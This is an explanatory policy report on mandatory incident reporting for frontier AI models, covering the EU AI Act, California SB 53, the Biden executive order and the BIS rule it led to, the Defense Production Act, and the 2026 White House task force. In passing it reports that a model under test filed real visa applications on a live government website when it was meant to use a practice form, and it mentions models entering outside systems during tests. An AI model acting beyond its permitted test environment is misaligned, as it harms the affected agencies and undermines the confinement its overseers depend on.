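# Mandatory reporting on high-risk AI models and how agencies carry it out

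## How a reporting mandate works

A reporting mandate legally requires a company to give specified information to a public body or to publish it. Banks, drug makers and airlines have had such duties for decades. In artificial intelligence, the duty applies to developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These developers must report what they are building, how they have tested it and what has gone wrong. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. US federal policy is less settled. President Biden ordered a reporting duty in 2023, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in October 2026 a White House task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately.

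### Why governments want reports

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models because they test them before outsiders have access, keep the logs of what the models did, and know which safeguards failed. Regulators see the released product and whatever the company chooses to publish. In October 2026, for example, the US State Department learned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications on the department's live website in May and August. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form.

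California based its law on a version of this argument set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models. The report's evidence for the information gap comes largely from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These scores measure public disclosure in 2024, so they don't show how much governments had learned privately.

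Bommasani and colleagues give three uses a government has for the missing information. It buys AI products and needs to check them. It writes policy, and cannot judge whether developers' own precautions are enough without knowing what they are. It also enforces existing law with limited staff, who can choose their targets better if they know how each company behaves. The report also draws on older industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies did not fully share what they knew about the climate. The report states that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The comparison depends only on the weaker point that a company with privileged data and a commercial stake should not be the sole judge of what the data show.

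Bommasani and colleagues call their remedy "trust but verify". Developers, who know the technology best, design their own precautions and describe them. Other people can then check the description through outside evaluators, legal protection for employees who raise concerns, and a system for reporting harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues treat disclosure as a means to accountability, and often an insufficient one. They also ask who should receive the information. Journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to spot a harm, which favors publication, but some material is safer with an agency or an accredited auditor.

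Reporting also suits a legislature that does not yet know what else to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is carrying out its law, describes an "evidence dilemma": writing rules too early may entrench the wrong remedy, but waiting too long may leave the public exposed. A reporting duty produces evidence in the meantime without forbidding anything. The main objections are that disclosure can help attackers or competitors, that several governments may ask for the same facts in different formats, and that a frank account of a failure can end up in a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues accept the first two as real trade-offs, which they would manage by tailoring each disclosure to a purpose and aligning requirements across jurisdictions.

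### From legal power to penalty

A reporting mandate needs a legal power to require information, a definition of the companies it covers, a list of what they must report, agency rules and forms, an office to receive the reports, and a consequence for failing to report. If any one of these is missing, the others are ineffective.

An agency first needs the legal power to require reports, because a company may otherwise decline to answer. A legislature can create that power and the duty to report in one statute, as California did with SB 53, its frontier AI law of 2025. A president must rely on a statute that Congress has already passed, as Biden's 2023 order did with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial capacity for national defense. If a court had read that act more narrowly than the White House did, the reporting scheme would have lost its legal basis.

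A mandate's definition of coverage determines which companies must comply. Lawmakers usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes adding a revenue test. If the threshold is too high, it covers no companies. A threshold based on size alone can also miss dangerous models. This was one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, since small, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

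If the law is vague about what a report must contain, a company can comply with a vague document. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the EU AI Act's four special duties for the most powerful models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity) are broadly worded and contain no specific compliance measures. The EU's solution is to put the detail in a separate Code of Practice, which developers may choose to follow.

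Agency rules and forms set the format, deadline and address that a compliance officer needs to carry out a reporting duty. In October 2026 the White House reversed the usual order by announcing the duty before designing the procedure. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced the disclosure requirement on October 9, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The task force did not assign an official to design the disclosure process until its first formal meeting on October 15, when it chose Under Secretary of War Emil Michael. Between those dates, a developer with something to report had a duty to disclose it, according to the White House, but no standard procedure for doing so.

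The receiving office needs people who can understand a technical report, handle secrets and decide which reports are urgent. A statute can name the office, but its staff and budget depend on later decisions. Without enough qualified staff, reports may go unread and have no effect outside the companies that wrote them. Singer and colleagues list how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

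The last part of a mandate is the penalty for failing to report, typically a fine or a suit by an attorney general. An incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that all of this would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Without a penalty, a company therefore risks more by reporting than by staying silent. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the October 9 statement described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

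### Statutes, orders, rules, guidance and promises

These measures differ in whom they bind and how hard they are to undo, though journalists tend to call them all "rules" or "mandates".

A statute binds the companies it describes until the legislature repeals or amends it or a court strikes it down. Congress can also displace a US state law with a federal law, which is called preemption. The EU AI Act belongs in this class too, because it is a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and changing it takes another act of the EU's legislators.

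An executive order is a binding instruction from the president to executive agencies. It applies to private companies only where it draws on a power that Congress has granted. A president can cancel it in a day with another order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Trump signed a further order on January 23, 2025. According to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, that order required officials to review immediately every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the Biden order. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes it more strongly, as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models.

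Trump's order on frontier models, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), imposes requirements on agencies but not on companies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to certain models. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The order also required agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Digital Policy Alert's *Initiative implementing AI cybersecurity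 clearinghouse rules* dates its launch to July 14, six weeks after the signing.

An agency rule binds companies much as a statute does, within the limits of the power Congress gave the agency. Under the usual US procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. This process is slow, and repeal generally requires the same procedure, so a final rule tends to outlast an executive order. A proposed rule is not binding, and the one that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 to require reporting by AI developers was never finalized.

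Agency guidance describes what the agency considers good practice. Companies don't have to follow it, and the agency can revise it at any time. On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. Guidance can still gain some force indirectly if a contract incorporates it or a court uses it to judge what a careful company would have done.

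A voluntary agreement depends on the signatory keeping its word, unless the parties make it a contract, and a company can usually withdraw. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it commits them to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight but creates no legally binding rules. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) uses the phrase "morally binding", which has no legal meaning. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is also optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

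The October 9 demand does not fit neatly into any of these classes. Those who made it call it an obligation, but they issued it as a statement to the press. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting six days later, starting a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. That window runs to mid-February 2027. According to the White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that nearly a month later, officials were still discussing standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. For now, companies have reason to comply mainly because they want to stay on good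 terms with the government.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

In debates about reporting, a "high-risk model" usually means a very capable general-purpose model that could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out a major cyberattack with little human control. The model is considered high-risk because of what it can do, regardless of who uses it. Reporting mandates for frontier developers concern these models.

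The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" differently. Its "high-risk systems" are products that people use in sensitive settings such as hiring or medicine, where a wrong output can deny someone a job or harm a patient. A simple program that ranks job applications can fall in this class even if it was cheap to train and can do nothing else. The act calls the most capable general models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and sets separate duties for them. Both sets of duties can apply to one product. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on a frontier model, the company is responsible for the high-risk system and the model's developer is responsible for the model.

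Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute to identify very capable models. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS, for operations per second, measures a machine's speed.) The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A computer performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to perform that many. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from a tenth of that amount.

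Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it from the size of the training run before releasing a model, whereas there is no agreed unit for danger. But compute is a stand-in for danger, and better methods can produce the same ability with less compute. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as the threshold number.

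### The main measures

| Measure | Date | Body in charge | Legal form | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Commerce Department | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | 2024 | BIS | Proposed agency rule | Never finalized |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | European AI Office | EU regulation | In force |
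| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | European AI Office | Voluntary code linked to the act | In use |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | State statute | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | State statute | Enacted; amended 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Illinois state authorities | State statute | Enacted |
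| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Executive order; voluntary for developers | In force |
| Super Intelligence accord | September 2026 | White House working group | Voluntary agreement | Signed; not legally binding |
| Incident disclosure demand | October 9, 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Task force statement | No penalty specified; process in design as of early November |
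| Incident practices for AI training and testing | October 16, 2026 | NIST, NSA, CISA | Agency guidance | Published; voluntary |

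## The 2023 executive order and its unfinished reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 led to one mandatory survey of AI developers and one proposed rule. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from developers, and the department sent out its survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS, the Commerce agency in charge, proposed a rule in September that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order the following January, before BIS had finalized the rule.

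### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order covered companies that were developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

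The order (Federal Register, 2023) required these companies to report "on an ongoing basis". They had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how they guarded them, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what they had done in response.

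NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, but companies were to start reporting within 90. Until the guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had conducted on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. At least for this interim period, the wording covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a company that had done few tests would have had little to report. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the order more broadly, as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting.

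Companies, individuals, and other organizations that owned large computing clusters (groups of linked machines that can train a model together) had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and computing power. This applied even if they trained no models themselves.

The order left Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and set interim conditions until it did. These covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that the state laws later adopted, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered computing clusters that were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, but real training runs take longer because machines rarely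 reach their theoretical maximum. Covington expected most AI systems to fall outside the reporting duty.

### What section 705 allows

The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the act's three remaining titles. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power to gather information under section 705.

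Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, authorizes the president to obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the act. In 2003, Congress specified that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether the US industrial base can support the national defense.

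The section also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that an inquiry begins only after a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal agency already has adequate data. A person who receives a subpoena has a right to counsel.

Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The prison term is more serious, but it requires a criminal conviction and proof that the failure was willful. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that ignores a court order enforcing a subpoena risks being punished for contempt.

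If a company requests confidential treatment for the information it submits, officials may not disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent the January survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Two companies could therefore have reported on the same danger using tests that were not comparable.

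Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The order required companies to report on their models, but it did not give Commerce the power to approve or delay a release.

### The rule BIS proposed

The order called for continuing reports, but a survey collects answers only once. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have added section 702.7 to its regulations on industrial surveys (Federal Register, 2024). The public had until October 11 to comment.

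The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers could qualify as well as businesses. Covered persons had to notify BIS by email if they were carrying out, or planned within the next six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition or development of a computing cluster above a set size.

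BIS changed the order's interim reporting conditions. It raised the network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading linked machines across several sites. It moved biological models to a separate survey and specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, two companies could have reported totals for the same run that differed by a factor of two.

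The notification was only the start of the process. BIS would reply with questions, and the company then had to meet a series of deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of covered activities | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 calendar days |
| Resubmit an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days after BIS gives notice |
| Answer follow-up questions meant to clarify | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
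| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each quarterly date, for seven quarters after the last covered activity |

The questions had to address the subjects named in the executive order, which were training, weights, red-team results, and other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. Under the rule, however, they "may not be limited to" those subjects, and BIS would prescribe the form of the answers in instructions sent after each notification. The rule therefore fixed who reported and when, but left most of the reports' content to BIS, which could have made them far more or less demanding without amending the rule.

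BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one person's work. According to the notice, the threshold for models was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was mainly for the next generation of models. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds over time, although raising the thresholds could slow that growth.

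### Objections to the thresholds and BIS's defense

BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive", and whether the thresholds were right. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

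The proposed rule was open to this objection because it defined dangerous models by what they could do but relied on compute to trigger a notification. BIS's follow-up questions could have identified harmless models above the threshold, though answering them would have put some burden on the companies. BIS would still have missed dangerous models below the threshold because it would not have known whom to ask. The rule's only remedy was BIS's promise to update the technical conditions as the technology changed.

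When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was imperative for national defense and American technological leadership that AI models withstand cyberattacks and carry a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. These are reasons for the government to want the information, but they don't establish whether a statute on defense supply allowed the government to demand it.

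### Whether the act reached this far

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, pointed to a mismatch between the order's aims and its legal basis. The order addressed broad social harms such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, but its testing and reporting requirements relied on a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" until the law became a general tool for intervening in the economy. Grabow is mainly concerned with the law's use to subsidize favored industries, rather than to collect reports.

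The complaint about social harms hardly applies to section 4.2(a) of the order, which covered security, weapons and cyberattacks but not jobs. Discrimination came up only in the proposed rule's definition of red-teaming, which included discriminatory outputs among the flaws that testers look for.

Section 705 covers "any person" and does not exempt commercial firms, so its text offers little support for another possible objection, that frontier models are commercial products sold mostly to ordinary customers. A study of the industrial base that left out companies serving mainly civilians would miss much of what the military depends on.

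Whether section 705 covers the purpose of the inquiry is harder to settle. Buchanan described the reports as a check on products before their release to the public, which is not one of the purposes in section 705. The Federal Register notice of September 2024 gave a defense rationale. BIS wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. The government could then decide whether to stimulate development of particular models, which is the kind of action that Title III supports.

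This rationale fits some of the reports better than others. The number of developers, their training plans, and the location and size of their clusters are the sort of facts an industry study collects. Reliability and the security of model weights also fit if the military intends to rely on the models. The results of biological weapons tests fit least well, because they measure what a malicious user could do with a product rather than what American industry can supply. BIS argued that such results would show whether the industrial base needed investment to counter the danger, and the act's definition of national defense helps this argument because it includes homeland security. The connection is still indirect, and the questions were unusual for BIS, which says most of its surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research.

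The quarterly schedule is easier to defend than the open-ended list of questions. The word "study" may suggest a single exercise, but section 705 separately allows the president to require reports by regulation and does not limit him to one. The section also requires an inquiry's scope and purpose to be defined before it begins. BIS could have met that requirement by defining the scope of each round of questions. If it had relied on the phrase "may not be limited to" to ask about anything it liked, a company could reasonably have objected.

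Based on the text of Section 705, the defenders have the better case for most of what BIS wanted to collect, as long as the government only collects information. The section doesn't authorize the government to license a model, delay its release or order a company to change it, and neither the order nor the proposed rule claimed that power. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

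### Reports on foreign cloud customers

The order used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign developers who rent American computers. The act gives the president economic powers during a declared national emergency. Biden relied on an emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015, and his message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, presented the new duties as a response to it. The order gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Each report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to stop working with foreign resellers who did not pass on the same information. Within 180 days, Commerce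 also had to propose rules making providers ensure that foreign resellers verified their foreign customers' identities and kept records of their payment methods, contact details and internet addresses. Boak reported that Commerce had a draft rule for cloud companies by January 29, 2024. Trump's revocation withdrew the instruction to require these reports, but it did not by itself end the emergency, which a separate order had declared.

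### What ended in January 2025 and what remained

Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a list of earlier orders and actions. BIS had taken more than ten months after the Biden order to propose the reporting rule. Public comment closed 101 days before the revocation, which left BIS that long to read the comments, revise the text and publish a final rule.

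The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the power to collect them. BIS had based its proposal on the DPA, the Biden order, and Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which delegates the act's power to gather information to Commerce. BIS could in principle have finished the rule under the DPA and the 2012 order, but three days after the revocation Trump ordered a review of everything done under the Biden order, and no final rule followed.

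The government kept the companies' answers to the 2024 survey. The Federal Register notice confirms that BIS collected information responsive to the order, but does not name the companies or describe their answers. The confidentiality rule in section 705 protects those answers and does not lapse when a president revokes an order. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the survey revealed anything new to officials or changed any decision. Quarterly reporting, which would have shown how training plans and test results changed over time, never began.

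BIS has continued to survey other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on what holds back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defense industry. As long as the DPA remains in force, the administration could start a new survey of AI developers without a new statute.

### A statute that keeps expiring

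Congress has never made the DPA permanent. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest from October to November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the annual defense bill of December 2025 then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026.

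The current deadline, December 11, 2026, comes from a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the law's wording on the DPA. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the House taking up the measure on September 1, with a division of such extensions attached to the spending provisions. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House then cleared it 370 to 48. The president signed it the next day. Trump has since used the DPA himself; *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported in October that he had declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defense.

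A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August. The bill would narrow the president's power to put federal contracts first by tying it to declared emergencies and disasters. It would also widen the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, which could make questions about biological misuse easier to defend.

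If Congress lets the act lapse on December 11, it will be unclear whether the president can still use the information power in section 705. The text of that section allows its use while the act is in effect and for two years afterward. But a note in the U.S. Code indicates that section 705 ends under the act's general expiry clause, and the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the four sections that the clause exempts. A company that received a new AI survey after a lapse could argue that the power had expired, and the government could reply that it had two more years.

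## What the White House can require without a new statute

In June 2026, President Trump invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. By October, his task force was telling them that reporting incidents was "not optional". Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports in those months, and the task force cited no older one. Existing statutes let federal agencies compel some reports, but each covers only certain companies or certain facts. For other reports, the administration relies on its power to buy, to license exports, to investigate and to prosecute.

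### The June order and the unpublished framework

Under Executive Order 14409, a "covered frontier model" is one that crosses a classified threshold for cyber capability. The order lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft on May 21 after Trump reportedly raised concerns that it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese models.

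The NSA can test any model it can buy or download, and can label it "covered" whether or not the developer agrees. In that limited sense, companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the scheme, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. But the order's text, as published by the White House, attaches no duty to that label, and the NSA needs the developer's help to test a model still in development.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits but does not mention reporting. A later reporting duty would therefore not contradict it, but would need its own legal basis. The order also does not specify what happens to a company that does not volunteer. Arnold & Porter thinks this leaves agencies room to create incentives, and warns that voluntary standards may later become requirements in government contracts.

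Officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. The official who confirmed this did not describe its contents. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

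The government can keep a voluntary framework secret, but it would have trouble enforcing a mandatory rule that it had not published. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency generally cannot penalize someone for ignoring a rule that it was required to publish in the Federal Register but didn't, unless that person had actual and timely notice of the terms. Companies at the August meeting may have had such notice, but a developer that was not invited would have a strong defense.

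### The September accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, and describes the accord as a one-page document with no penalties and no timeline.

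*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls, audits and board oversight. These checks are done by the company or someone it hires, and a company could carry out all of them without telling the government about an incident. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord a binding regulation, which suggests that officials knew it was not yet binding.

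A court would be unlikely to enforce the accord as a contract, since the signatories made general promises and the president called it only "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might have an easier route, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company told the public that an outside auditor was checking its models and never hired one, the FTC could bring a case, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A company that made no public claim, or withdrew its promise openly, would be much harder to pursue.

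### What the October 9 statement orders

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan reports that the force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups.

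The force issued its statement on October 9, hours after Anthropic told it about incidents involving government systems. In the statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, the force demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and the organizations involved, and that it provide "remediation services" to anyone its models had harmed. The force also demanded that all "SI companies" disclose incidents immediately, remedy the harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and put safeguards in place.

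The statement does not define "incident", which in ordinary English covers both a model breaking into a bank and a model giving one customer a wrong answer. It also does not set a threshold of harm, name an office to receive the reports, or specify whether "immediately" means an hour after the event or an hour after the company understands it. That difference matters because Anthropic said it discovered the incidents in late September, though some had happened months earlier.

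It is also unclear which companies the demand covers. The text refers to "SI companies" and "all companies" without defining either, and Curi and colleagues took it to cover every AI company. That reading could include a small firm that builds an app on someone else's model. It would also include Microsoft and Amazon, although they had declined to sign the accord that is apparently the only agreement the statement mentions, a "memorandum of understanding" with frontier labs.

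The statement bases the demand on that memorandum, the creation of the task force, and the government's "fundamental responsibility" to protect its systems and the public, none of which is a statute. The government does have that responsibility, but this does not establish which powers it may use to meet it. Trump also could not give the task force a power over companies that he did not have. On penalties, the statement says only that delay and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated".

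*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. The directive creates no new offense of failing to report, and legally it is best understood as a forceful request from officials who have other powers. Ferguson's agency can investigate a company that ignores the request, and Michael's department can stop buying from that company.

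### The charter and the December deadlines

The 120-day window opened with the task force's charter on October 15 and ends on February 12, 2027. Stan reports that the president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, and that Michael's reporting system is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The charter and its deadline apply to the officials and don't require companies to do anything.

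On December 3, the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the commitments the White House published on X. The companies listed include SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
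| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they do not change the accord's legal status. A Semafor report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord "nonbinding". Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments involves sending the auditor's findings to the government, so a company could meet every deadline without reporting anything to the government.

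### Leverage in place of a statute

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, showing how much it could do without the industry's consent. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

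Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends technology abroad or, in many cases, releases it to a foreign national in the United States. The act exempts these decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review, so the department can act quickly and a company has few ways to object. The department can also ask for information in a license application and attach reporting conditions to the license. This power depends on a foreign recipient or destination, so it would not support a general duty to report, for example, that a model had damaged an American company's computers during a test in California.

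Procurement is a more natural basis for incident reports. Standard defense contracts already require contractors to report cyber incidents affecting their networks within 72 hours. A developer that accepted a similar clause for AI incidents would breach its contract if it failed to report one. A government-wide clause would usually need a public comment period, but an agency can negotiate a clause into a single contract without one.

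The president can also set purchasing policy under a 1949 statute, the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act. Federal appeals courts disagreed over whether that act authorized President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' employees. A duty to report failures of a product the government is buying is more closely connected to purchasing than the vaccine requirement was. But it could not cover a developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through a contractor.

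The June order told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws on computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. Arnold & Porter point out that the order created no new crimes. On December 3, the Justice Department issued guidance on prosecution under existing law. None of the three laws named in the order requires a company to report what its model did, and prosecutors must generally prove a guilty state of mind. That would be difficult if a model entered an outside system during a test and no employee meant it to.

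The threat of prosecution can still encourage a company to come forward early and show good faith, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to say as little as possible. A company may decline to answer a voluntary question, but any answer it gives must be truthful, because a separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully mislead the government about something material.

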